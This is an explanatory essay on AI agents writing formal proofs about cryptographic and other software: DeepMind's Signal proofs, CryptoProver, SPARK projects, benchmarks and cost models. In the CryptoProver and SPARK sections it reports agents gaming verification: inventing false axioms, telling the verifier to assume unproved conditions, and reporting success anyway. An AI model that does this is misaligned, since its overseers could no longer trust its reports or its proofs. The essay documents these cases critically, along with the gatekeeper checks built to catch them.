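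Nobody can prove this outright, because nobody has proved that Diffie–Hellman is hard to break. The theorem instead says that anyone who could win the game could also break Diffie–Hellman or one of the other cryptographic functions. Rabin's link between his encryption scheme and factoring was an argument of this kind. Such proofs usually end in an inequality, roughly:

```
attacker's advantage in the game
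    <=  chance of breaking Diffie-Hellman
      + chance of breaking the cipher
      + chance of breaking each other function used
```

If every term on the right is tiny, so is the attacker's advantage.

The computational theorems about Signal cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They apply only to attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic result shows that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker. A symbolic model can represent such an attacker by letting it solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, and Said and Morio consider this kind of attacker in their own model of Signal.

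DeepMind has therefore not proved that the actual bits of a Signal message are safe from a quantum computer. The Triple Ratchet also contains a component, SPQR, which Signal added so that conversations could recover from a theft even if the thief had a quantum computer. The agents proved only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet, which lacks SPQR.

### How AlphaProof Code works

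The researchers linked version 0.105.4 of libsignal into a small command-line program and compiled it with the standard Rust compiler for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. The proofs cover about 560 KB of code, or 140,000 machine instructions, according to Antipov's *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (2026).

The researchers guided the specifications, working with an AI agent to express Signal's security goals in Lean. They used Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and human experts reviewed each specification. The attacker in these specifications controls the network and Signal's servers, and may steal long-term keys or everything one person's program has stored. The specifications and definitions take up about 18,000 lines, and about 8,000 more describe what AArch64 instructions do.

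Gemini agents then searched for proofs without human help. A gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved statement, so an agent could not weaken the theorem to make it easier to prove. Unlike Claude when it proved that libraries do not crash, the agents also could not patch the program, because the theorems were about libsignal's existing code.

Five people finished the proof work in four weeks. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, though the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says "over three million". The larger figure works out to 250 lines of proof for each line that people have to trust, and about 46 for each machine instruction. Claude's crash proofs took about 33 lines per instruction. Those proofs were in Rocq and about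 a different processor, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that proving secrecy did not take vastly more lines per instruction than proving the absence of crashes.

The 26,000 trusted lines are still a lot to read, more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. A mistake in them could leave a theorem true but much weaker than it looks.

### Two old bugs and fifteen gaps

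To test whether the specifications were strong enough to rule out real bugs, the researchers took two that Signal had fixed long before and put them back into a separate copy of the code. One made the program save an insecure session state, and the other broke the check on a public key when two people reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is better evidence than failing to find a proof, which might only mean that the agents gave up too soon.

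The test shows that the specifications can detect at least some real mistakes. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both beforehand. They found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, according to the WIRED report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

Antipov reports that they did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, though these were in the published argument and not in Signal's code. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had trusted mathematicians to find such errors by reading and reusing each other's proofs. Security proofs for protocols are long, intricate and not widely read, so they may benefit from a proof checker more than most mathematics does.

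### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob already have each other's correct identity keys. In practice, Alice's program gets Bob's key from Signal's server, and a compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead. Alice would then have an encrypted conversation with the attacker, who could hold another with Bob and relay messages between them. The theorems allow for an attacker who controls the servers, but they don't cover this attack, which is the most direct one a malicious server could make.

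Signal originally let users defend against this by comparing "safety numbers" in person or over a channel they trusted. In 2026 it added an automatic alternative, which Hess (2026) explains in *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats*. Signal keeps a log of every user's public keys, and each user's app periodically checks that the keys in its own entry are correct. Three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, sign the log so that everyone sees the same version. A fully malicious server could still show different people different logs for up to a week before their apps warned them. DeepMind's proofs do not cover either defence.

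They also exclude the code that generates keys. If an attacker can predict the numbers a and b, the rest of the protocol can't keep the messages secret. This has happened in other software, when the Debian project changed the encryption library OpenSSL in a way that made its keys guessable.

The proofs also do not cover leaks through timing or power use, other secrets in memory, group chats, people with several devices, or the feature that hides who sent a message. They apply to the small command-line program and not directly to the Android and iOS apps. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the researchers expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even then, the apps' interfaces and the phone's operating system handle each message before encryption and after decryption, so a malicious operating system could copy it without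 breaking any cryptography.

### Proving the arithmetic underneath

The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic functions are correct. The specifications state what each function should do, but the agents did not prove that the code does it. Experts had verified some such functions by hand, including those in HACL* and Fiat-Crypto, and AI can now do similar work cheaply.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that directs a coding agent to write proofs in the automated verifier Verus. The researchers tried it on curve25519-dalek, the Rust library that Signal uses for elliptic-curve arithmetic. People supplied a precondition and postcondition for each public function, along with a library of trusted mathematical facts. The agent, running on Claude Fable 5, wrote the intermediate specifications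 and proofs in 11.4 hours, at a cost of $467. The library's developers had reported that their own verification took three people five months.

The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the developers presumably spent part of those five months writing material that CryptoProver was given. A model might also have seen their proof in training, even though the experiment blocked access to it. Sun and colleagues' other test avoids that second problem, because CryptoProver verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. It verified only the portable version, not the fast ones for particular processors.

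An earlier version of the system shows why a gatekeeper matters. The researchers took the verified library and removed every proof, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After 52 hours, the agent reported that it had completed 97.1% of the verification. The prompt had forbidden it to make up axioms or break other proofs, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had made up, 10 of which were false. In five other cases, its changes had broken proofs elsewhere in the library.

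The prompt had also forbidden changes to the specification being proved, and software enforced that rule, which held through all 451 rounds. The researchers then added automatic checks for the other rules and restarted the agent more often, because the made-up axioms had all come from long sessions. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had been capable of the work. A more capable agent might cheat less because it would need to less often, but it could also find loopholes that the checks do not cover.

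CryptoProver's result can't complete DeepMind's on its own, because it concerns Rust source code and so depends on the compiler, while DeepMind's theorems concern machine code. Someone would also have to show that the postconditions in Verus match the assumptions in Lean.

### From libsignal to the apps

Said and Morio instead wrote symbolic models of two apps that people use, Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web. They used Tamarin, an automated prover for protocols, to prove authentication and the secrecy of the first shared key. To check whether the apps behave like the models, they recorded the running apps' network messages and cryptographic operations, and a monitor compared each event with those the model allowed.

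The method works even when the source code is secret. Modelling WhatsApp Web, connecting the monitor and running the experiments took three person-weeks. The work also revealed undocumented differences between libsignal and WhatsApp's modified copy of it, so DeepMind's theorems may not hold for WhatsApp. But like Microsoft's checks on recorded runs of its cloud ledger, the monitoring only covers what the apps did while the monitor was running. It cannot detect timing leaks or bugs in code that did not run.

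Both models also reproduce a known weakness in post-compromise security. Two devices can have more than one session, each made up of a handshake and the ratchet that follows it, and the app may start or switch sessions when, for example, a message fails to decrypt. The ratchet can shut a thief out of one session while the thief gets back in through another, so the whole conversation may not recover after a theft. This need not conflict with DeepMind's theorem, which has narrower conditions.

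Session handling is one of the later stages of Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced the project on 21 April 2026, according to slides by de Moura (2026), *Lean*. The Beneficial AI Foundation planned to start with the abstract protocols and the individual Rust functions, then connect the two, and then verify how sessions and protocols work together. DeepMind connected the protocols to the code for one-to-one chats less than seven months after the announcement, by working from machine code. Signal Shot has a broader goal, which Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes as verifying the Signal app as well as the protocol.

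Any such proof also has to be updated as the code changes. Said and Morio tested an April 2026 version of Signal Desktop with libsignal 0.88.1, and by November DeepMind's proofs were about version 0.105.4. Signal already has some experience of maintaining proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR that are rechecked automatically whenever the code changes, so that engineers are alerted if a change might make the program crash. Those proofs cover a much weaker property than secrecy, in a much smaller piece of code.

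### Why cryptographic code suits proof

DeepMind's researchers could start from existing definitions of "secure". Cryptographers had spent decades defining forward secrecy and similar ideas mathematically, and had already analyzed Signal's protocol on paper and with automated tools. For individual functions, a published standard usually specifies the right output for every input. Few other kinds of software have specifications this precise before anyone considers proving the software correct.

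The code is also unusually self-contained. A cipher takes a key and some bytes and returns other bytes, regardless of what a screen looks like or whether a bank accepts a payment. Experts had already examined libsignal closely, so most of the theorems were already true when the agents started. By contrast, Claude had to patch many ordinary libraries before it could prove that they do not crash.

Proof is useful here because the code is much harder to understand than its purpose. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that shipped code rarely resembles the clean algorithm in the standard, because programmers rearrange it for speed and for particular processors. A single arithmetic error can undermine a sound design. Buterin's secure core would consist of software like this.

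Microsoft's own project suggests that AI can extend such proofs to many more cryptographic functions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports 237,000 lines of Lean that prove 16,700 lines of Rust are memory-safe, functionally correct and free of crashes. AI agents wrote proofs on their own and helped translate the published standards into Lean, but experts still had to design and review the translations.

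The method could therefore spread fairly quickly to other encryption protocols that cryptographers have already analyzed. The evidence is much weaker outside cryptography. Chaudhuri told reporters that there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software, and Google called the method computationally demanding. A better prover might remove the computational problem. But a hospital that wanted a similar proof for its patient records would have no published definition of secrecy to start from. Its staff would first have to agree on who may see which records, including in an emergency, and on what an attacker might already know.

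## Writing new code together with its proof

Claude's proofs about open-source libraries and DeepMind's proofs about Signal both started from code written without proof in mind. An AI that writes a program from scratch can choose a language, structure and invariants that make the proof easier.

In liblzma's decoder, for example, agents had to prove nearly the same thing about 32 copies of one section of code. Someone writing a new decoder could put that code in one function, prove it correct once and call it wherever needed.

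The choice of programming language also affects how much has to be proved. Proofs about machine code compiled from C have to show, for every write to memory, that the write leaves everything else the program relies on unchanged. Rust's compiler normally lets only one part of a program change a piece of data at a time, so a verifier for Rust can assume much of this without proving it.

### How an agent and a verifier work together

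Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list a of n numbers. The specification requires the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every element. The agent proposes this code, with the invariant that m is in the list:

```
m = a[0];  i = 1;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] > m)  m = a[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
return m;
```

The verifier reports that a[0] might not exist because the list could be empty. The agent can add the precondition that n is at least 1, but a person should approve this because it narrows the guarantee.

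The verifier then reports that the result might be too small and gives a counterexample in which the list is [0, 5], i is 2 and m is 0. The program can never reach that state, because it would already have set m to 5. But the invariant allows it, and the verifier uses only the invariant to work out what is true after the loop. The agent leaves the code alone and strengthens the invariant by adding that m is at least as large as every element before position i. The proof now succeeds. If the code had contained a real bug, such as a < in place of the >, no invariant would have worked and the agent would have had to change the code.

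Much of the agent's skill lies in working out why a check failed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an instruction file that has agents classify each failed check as a real bug, a missing condition, a weak invariant, a missing statement of what stays unchanged, or a limit of the solver. The agents try quick repairs before they give the solver more time.

### The vericoding benchmark

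In vericoding, an AI writes code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 specifications, about half of them new problems.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

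Adding a plain-English description did not significantly improve the results. On the narrower task of verification alone in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

The three sets of problems differ, so the scores depend on more than the language. But the order is unsurprising. Dafny passes most of the proof to a solver, and its ordinary integers have no upper limit. Verus also uses a solver, but the program must satisfy Rust's compiler and its integers can overflow. In Lean, the model usually has to write more of the proof itself.

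In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) wrote the same data structure in both languages. It stores a set of numbers below some limit d as single bits, packed into 64-bit words. The Lean version calculates the number of words as (d + 63) / 64, while the Verus version divides d by 64 and adds one if there is a remainder. Both give the same answer, but d + 63 could overflow a machine integer, as the sum in binary search did. Lean's natural numbers have no limit, so the addition is safe there. The Lean version also makes the number of words part of the data's type, so the wrong number would not compile. The list in the Verus version can have any length, so the programmer has to state and prove separately that the length is right.

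The 2025 scores are now mostly out of date. DeepMind's agents have since written millions of lines of Lean about Signal, so Lean's low score reflected the models of the time more than a lasting limit. Benchmarks have also moved towards larger programs. *VeruSAGE* takes 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had already verified with Verus.

Vericoding starts from a finished specification. *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, also covers writing the specification. VeriBench, from Stanford, has models translate Python into Lean and gives more credit for meaningful theorems than for a few worked examples. But it is hard to judge which theorems are meaningful. In one of VeriBench's illustrations, the program is defined as Lean's built-in addition, and the preferred theorem, that the program adds, does little more than restate that definition.

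### Security software in Ada/SPARK

Philipp, who works at the security company secunet, had AI agents build complete security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification and based on a subset of Ada. The agents, which used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, the annotations and most of the specifications, while Philipp gave high-level direction and reviewed the results.

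| Software | Lines of code | What the proofs establish |
|---|---:|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | Functional correctness for hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange; no run-time errors for the rest |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | Functional correctness for reading its input formats; no run-time errors for the code that handles signatures |
| Secure web connections and a messaging client | 15,000 | No run-time errors |
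| Private-network software | 6,700 | No run-time errors |
| SSH, for remote logins | 3,800 | No run-time errors |
| A lookup table written by a person | 1,800 | Functional correctness |

SPARK's verifier generated 49,280 conditions to prove for these 77,700 lines. Automatic solvers proved nearly all of them, and the agents proved the rest in Isabelle. The messaging client runs without an ordinary operating system and can exchange messages with existing servers. However, most of the code reached only AdaCore's silver level, which rules out run-time errors but does little to show that the output is correct.

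Philipp therefore added other checks. The agents compared the cryptographic functions' output with published answers, connected the network software to independent programs such as OpenSSH, and ran tools that look for timing leaks. Two of the defects these checks caught show how a program can pass every proof and still be wrong.

One mistake was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. FrodoKEM packs the bits of a message into a series of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. The code satisfied its specification, which required only that it never crash, and passed the published tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

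The other bug was in SSH, where both computers calculate their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange still worked because it did not use those keys, but OpenSSH and the agent's program could not exchange their first encrypted packet. Two copies of the agent's program would have calculated the same wrong keys and communicated without trouble, so testing the program against itself would probably have missed the bug.

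A proof could have caught either mistake if someone had written the relevant part of the standard as a formal specification. Philipp wants standards bodies to publish such specifications alongside the English text. That would help with encryption and network protocols, but most software has no published standard.

The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some conditions, it set the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this in his instructions, an agent excluded code from verification in many places. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, for example when the code communicates over a network, so Philipp relied on human review instead of banning it entirely.

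Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than writing and verifying comparable code by hand. The estimate is based on a single comparison between the about six weeks a junior developer spent on FrodoKEM and the about six hours Philipp spent supervising the agents. It mostly concerns proofs that code has no run-time errors, so it should not be applied to functional correctness.

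### A Python interpreter with planted bugs

An experiment in the October 2026 project with Theorem tested how much a proof adds to ordinary testing. Claude used Rust to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python. It used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a specification of how Python programs behave.

The experimenters ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the program that most people use to run Python. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases, and that the differences, which would be roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases.

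Anthropic also planted seven bugs in the interpreter, and random testing missed five of them. Verification has a clear advantage here, because no valid proof can exist for a version that breaks its specification, however rarely the bug appears. But the result also makes the 99.95% figure less reassuring. The proof shows only that the interpreter matches its specification. The evidence that the specification matches real Python comes from the random programs, and random testing can miss mistakes in a specification just as it missed bugs in the interpreter.

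Python makes this problem worse because nobody has defined it precisely. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that the manual covers normal use, and in odd cases "Python" means whatever CPython does. They had agents copy CPython's existing functions into Lean line by line, rather than write a new interpreter as Claude did. Before proving anything about a copy, the agents tested it against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs.

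By November 2026, a second agent had checked and accepted 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, including reports of about 55 bugs that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, so they guarantee something about the C code only if the copies are accurate. But existing Python users can benefit from the bug fixes, whereas a new interpreter helps only those who can work within its subset of the language.

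### Proving that a translation preserves behavior

AI could also replace old code by translating it into a language that is safer or easier to verify. The proof would then need to show that the new program behaves the same way as the old one. This avoids some of the difficulty of writing a specification, because the old program can serve as one.

Theorem tested this in lf-lean, published in February 2026. AI agents translated a logic and programming textbook's 1,276 definitions and theorem statements from Rocq to Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original.

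Equivalence needs a careful definition because the two languages store data differently. Theorem requires a function that converts each Rocq value to a Lean value and another that recovers the original value. A translated function must also give matching results for matching inputs. If f is the original function, g is its translation and c converts from Rocq to Lean, then c(f(x)) must equal g(c(x)) for every x.

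Equivalence is harder to define for statements. Under the simplest definition, any two true statements are equivalent, so an agent could translate "this compiler is correct" as "true". Theorem's definition therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

A tool generates the equivalence theorem directly from the Rocq source. An agent writes the Lean version, another tool converts that version back into Rocq so that both versions are in the same logic, and the agent proves them equivalent. People have to review the tool that generates the theorems, but not each theorem.

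The agents completed 1,237 of the 1,276 items without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years to do all of it. Theorem based that estimate on the pace of projects such as seL4 and CompCert, but the items were textbook exercises, which are probably easier. The 15 hours also exclude the time spent building the tools.

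In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026), the agents failed whenever they tried to translate an item together with more than nine others that it depended on. They succeeded once they could work on one item at a time and rely on those already proved. Even then, only 13% of the items that added 17 to 19 lines were easy for them, and none of the longer ones were. The translation was also about four times as long as the original, partly because the agents kept rewriting standard definitions instead of reusing them. Gross calls it "non-idiomatic", meaning that it is not how a Lean programmer would write, so it may be unpleasant to maintain even with a proof that it is equivalent to the original.

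### From C to Rust

Translating C is more useful but harder. DARPA (2024) announced a programme called TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could violate memory safety, so a successful translation would gain memory safety without anyone writing a proof. According to ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*, Dan Wallach, then TRACTOR's manager, said that chatbots' translations were "often very good, but not always".

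Rust also lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler can't check. A translator could turn C into unsafe Rust almost line by line and keep the original's memory bugs. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* aims instead for Rust as good as a skilled developer would write.

A proof that such a translation preserves behavior should require the same output only where the C standard defines what the original does. The small C library's second read, for example, returned 16 bytes from beyond the end of its data, and a translation that preserved all of the library's behavior would leak the same bytes. Someone still has to decide what the new program should do in the undefined cases. If it stops, the 16 bytes stay secret, but an attacker may be able to shut down a server by triggering the error.

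The theorem would also need definitions of C and Rust in a single logic, and Galois has counted dozens of incompatible definitions of C and related matters. Much of the work on TRACTOR is therefore likely to rely on weaker evidence at first. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), for example, describes a method that tests at scale whether the C and Rust versions are equivalent. According to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025), a team from four universities has $5 million from DARPA to build tools that convert C "safely and verifiably".

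Even safe Rust depends on a correct compiler. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) described ways of using AI to find bugs that automated tools usually miss. When the researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, it found dozens of counterexamples, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*. One was a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. Translating code into Rust would still remove most memory errors, since ordinary code is unlikely to contain such a counterexample by accident, but it offers less protection when an attacker can choose the code.

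### Replacing code or proving it

Software that people already use is hard to replace even when the new version is easy to write. When Anthropic moved the service through which customers reach its models from Python to Rust, Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), it was harder to show that the new service behaved like the old one, because users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test covers. A new service could have perfectly met a specification that left out those quirks and still have broken customers' programs. The engineers used the old service to check the new one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences.

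*To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (Hansen, 2026) proposes verifying existing code where possible and rewriting the rest. That is sensible, but the better choice also depends on the property to be proved. Agents can already prove useful theorems about memory safety and the absence of crashes in existing libraries, and users need only install a patched version. New code has a large advantage for functional correctness, because its author can write the specification and the program to fit each other. Replacement is most promising for components such as decoders and encryption routines, which have published standards and few undocumented quirks.

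If "most code" means most lines, proving new code as it is written is more likely to make most code proved than going back to prove existing code. If the amount of code in the world doubled and every new line came with a proof, half of all code would be proved, even if nobody proved any of the existing code. AI already writes code fast enough to make such growth plausible, though most of that code currently comes without proofs.

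If "most code" means the code most exposed to attackers, AI will have to secure old software too. A superintelligent AI could probably translate a library and prove the two versions equivalent far faster than people could review the result. It would still find places where the old program behaves strangely, and users would have to say whether they depend on that behavior.

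## What it would cost to prove the code in use, and who would adopt it

Even if an AI proves all the code it writes from now on, today's programs could still lack proofs. Somebody would have to pay to prove them, and their owners would have to install the proved versions. Two estimates of the cost are very far apart. Extrapolating from the experts' work on seL4 implies that proving Linux would take hundreds of millions of person-years. The verification company Theorem, which assumes that AI will keep improving quickly, estimates that proving most of a large open-source collection would cost about $134 million.

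### If effort grows with the square of code size

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* draws on studies of proofs that people wrote by hand. They suggest that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and that the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. In parts of seL4, the specification grew roughly in proportion to the code. Together these findings imply that doubling the code quadruples the effort. The essay takes seL4 as its reference, with 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, so a program of n lines would take E person-years:

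```
E = 20 × (n / 10,000)²
```

The essay's limit for a major project is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that went into writing Linux. If AI makes verification ten times faster, the same limit allows a program only about three times as long, because the effort grows with the square of the program's length.

| Speed-up from AI | Longest program within 7,500 person-years | Person-years for Linux (40 million lines) |
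|---|---:|---:|
| None | 194,000 lines | 320 million |
| 10-fold | 612,000 lines | 32 million |
| 100-fold | 1.9 million lines | 3.2 million |
| 350-fold | 3.6 million lines | 910,000 |
| 10,000-fold | 19 million lines | 32,000 |

The last two rows use companies' own claims. Theorem claims a 350-fold speed-up for its textbook translation. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth, founded in 2026, says AI speeds up verification at least 100-fold and its own tools add another factor of 100. The company's announcement gave no benchmark results. Even a 10,000-fold speed-up would not be enough for Linux, which would need a speed-up of about 43,000-fold.

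Proof effort could grow with the square of the code's size. Every system call in seL4 has to preserve the kernel's invariants, and a kernel with twice as many system calls might also have twice as many invariants. There would then be four times as many combinations of call and invariant to check.

The formula is based on little data. The essay takes its cost figure from a single project and extrapolates to a program 4,000 times as long. It also leaves out the cost of writing the specification.

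Some other hand-written proofs fit the formula well. For a hash function of 300 lines, it predicts about one person-week, which is what the HACL* team needed. For CompCert's 5,900 lines, it predicts 7 person-years, and published estimates range from 3 to 6. But for 3,000 lines of code like the verified arithmetic in Chrome, it predicts less than two person-years. Jason Gross, who worked on that arithmetic before he co-founded Theorem, puts the effort at fifteen, according to VentureBeat. The extra effort probably went into building a generator that can produce code for many different primes.

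The formula's estimate also depends heavily on how a program is divided. In *Formal verification techniques*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, DemiMarie (2025) argues that effort grows with the square of each module's size, not the whole program's. If engineers could split Linux into 4,000 modules of 10,000 lines and prove each one separately, at 20 person-years per module, the total would be 80,000 person-years, or 1/4,000 of what the formula gives for Linux as a whole. A 100-fold speed-up would cut that to 800 person-years.

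At $200,000 per person-year, 80,000 person-years would cost $16 billion, but DemiMarie expects proving Linux correct to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions. The lower figure depends on the modules having clean boundaries. If two modules change the same data, the proof of each has to account for the other. An AI could redraw the boundaries, but it would then be rewriting Linux as well as proving it correct.

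### How the AI-written proofs grew

In the proofs from 2026, length grew much more slowly than the square of code size. A typical program in the October experiment by Anthropic and Theorem has about 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines. The Signal program has 140,000 instructions, nearly eight times as many. If proof length grew with the square of code size, its proof would have about 36 million lines. Chaudhuri and colleagues report 6.5 million, even though their agents proved harder properties.

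The two liblzma functions make a better comparison because one team proved both with the same tools. When their code is measured after macro expansion, proof length grows in proportion to code length, not to its square.

A program's length is only a rough guide to how much work it takes to verify. Five people spent four weeks on the Signal proofs, which is about 0.4 person-years. If ten machine instructions correspond to one line of source code, the program is equivalent to 14,000 lines, and the formula predicts 39 person-years. On that assumption, AI reduced the human work about 100-fold. That figure excludes the cost of the computing and the earlier work on the agents. The essay had predicted speed-ups of only 3 to 10 times over the next few years.

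The computing for some proofs is already cheap. At $200,000 per person-year, the developers' verification of the elliptic-curve library would have cost about $250,000, while CryptoProver's run cost $467. The AI was given the specifications, but even if the rest of the work made up only a tenth of the developers' cost, it would still have cost more than 50 times as much as the AI's run.

The crash proofs were probably more expensive. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. If a line of Rocq takes 15 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, writing the billion lines that Keles reports would cost $375,000, or about $1,600 for each of the 239 completed harnesses. The agents also had to read files and reason about failed attempts, which could easily multiply the bill by ten. Even $16,000 per harness would be less than one month of an expert's time at the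 same salary.

The evidence therefore suggests that the effort of proving crash freedom and memory safety grows roughly in proportion to code size. The quadratic model remains plausible for proving the functional correctness of systems whose parts share a lot of data, at least until someone divides them into modules. Galois is trying to verify old C code with AI and hopes to cut the time from person-years to person-days, but it says it still has to show that the approach works at scale.

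### Proving a shared library once

The company Theorem estimated in 2026 that about $134 million could pay for proofs covering 95% of the machine code in Nix by the end of 2027. Nix is a collection of open-source packages with instructions for building each one. Proving each shared library once, then proving only the additional code in the packages that use it, lowers the cost.

Suppose 1,000 programs each have 2,000 lines of their own and use the same library of 20,000 lines. Proving every program from scratch would mean proving 22 million lines. Proving the library only once reduces that to about 2 million, roughly an 11-fold saving. The saving grows with the number of programs that use the library.

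Sharing works only if the library's theorem is useful to the programs that call it. Most of the October theorems are not useful to callers, because each covers only one harness. Theorems about harnesses like those from Lim and colleagues would be reusable, but someone would have to prove that each program follows the library's rules. If the library's specification leaves out a fact that one caller needs, the agents have to strengthen it and prove the library again.

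The price depends even more on which property is proved. Agents can apply the same definition of memory safety to every package, but nobody has a formal specification of what most of the packages should do. The $134 million is therefore best read as a price for proving generic properties. The remaining 5% of the machine code could also include some of the programs that are hardest to verify, and an attacker might need only one of them.

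The estimate's most important assumption is that AI's ability to write proofs will keep doubling every two months. That would mean seven doublings from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2027, making AI 128 times as capable at writing proofs. The table shows what happens if progress is slower. For simplicity, it assumes that each doubling halves the cost of a proof and that all the work is done at late-2027 prices.

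| Time for proving ability to double | Improvement by the end of 2027 | Cost at that time | When $134 million would be enough |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 months | 128-fold | $134 million | End of 2027 |
| 4 months | 11-fold | $1.5 billion | Early 2029 |
| 6 months | 5-fold | $3.4 billion | Spring 2030 |
| 12 months | 2.2-fold | $7.6 billion | Autumn 2033 |
| No improvement | None | $17 billion | Never |

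Slower progress therefore affects the project's completion date much more than its feasibility. Governments and the largest technology companies could afford even $17 billion, if the other assumptions hold. A superintelligent AI would presumably have more than 128 times the proving ability of the October 2026 models, and the price of computing might then matter more than the rate of improvement.

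The two models give such different answers mainly because the quadratic formula treats a program as one piece in which everything can affect everything else, whereas Theorem treats the Nix collection as many pieces with boundaries that a proof can use. Theorem's model probably fits Nix better, because Nix packages already use one another through fixed interfaces. The quadratic formula could be a better fit for a single large package, such as a browser.

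### When a proof is worth its price

Even a cheap proof can cost more than it saves. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* says that proof is not worth the cost for most software, even though the company sells it. Nethermind works on systems for Ethereum, where the case for proof is unusually strong. The paper's example is Balancer, a blockchain-based currency exchange that lost roughly $128 million to attackers.

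If a proof lowers the chance of a theft that size by one percentage point, it is worth about $1.3 million to whoever would bear the loss. If the worst bug in an office calendar would cost $10,000, the same reduction is worth $100. An expert would be too expensive for the calendar, and so would an AI at $467, but the calendar's owner could reasonably pay a few dollars. On this view, as AI gets cheaper, proofs spread gradually from the most valuable targets to ordinary programs.

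Kleppmann gives a second reason to buy proofs. He would rather have AI prove that the code it writes is correct than have a person review it. The cost of a proof should then be compared with the cost of bugs plus the cost of human review. If a reviewer who earns $100 an hour needs five hours to read a change, a $200 proof that makes the reading unnecessary saves $300, even if the code has no bugs. The saving is smaller if the reviewer has to read a long specification instead.

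### Verified programs that few people use

Some verified programs have existed for years without attracting many users. One is miTLS, an implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Researchers developed it over about ten years, but most developers stayed with OpenSSL, which is not verified. Applications call different functions to open a connection in miTLS than in OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite each application to switch.

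CompCert has also remained a specialist tool. Companies use it for some safety-critical software, but one of the most popular developer surveys doesn't list it as an option. Programs compiled with it run slightly slower, which matters more to most developers than a rare compiler bug.

Verified code has spread more easily when it replaced part of a program that people already used. Google put verified arithmetic behind the existing functions of its cryptographic library, so Chrome's users got it without having to choose it. Mozilla did the same with HACL* in Firefox, although it was an obstacle that the generated code didn't match Mozilla's usual style. Amazon replaced its authorization engine with a verified one that was three times as fast. In all three cases, the organization that controlled the software made the change for everyone.

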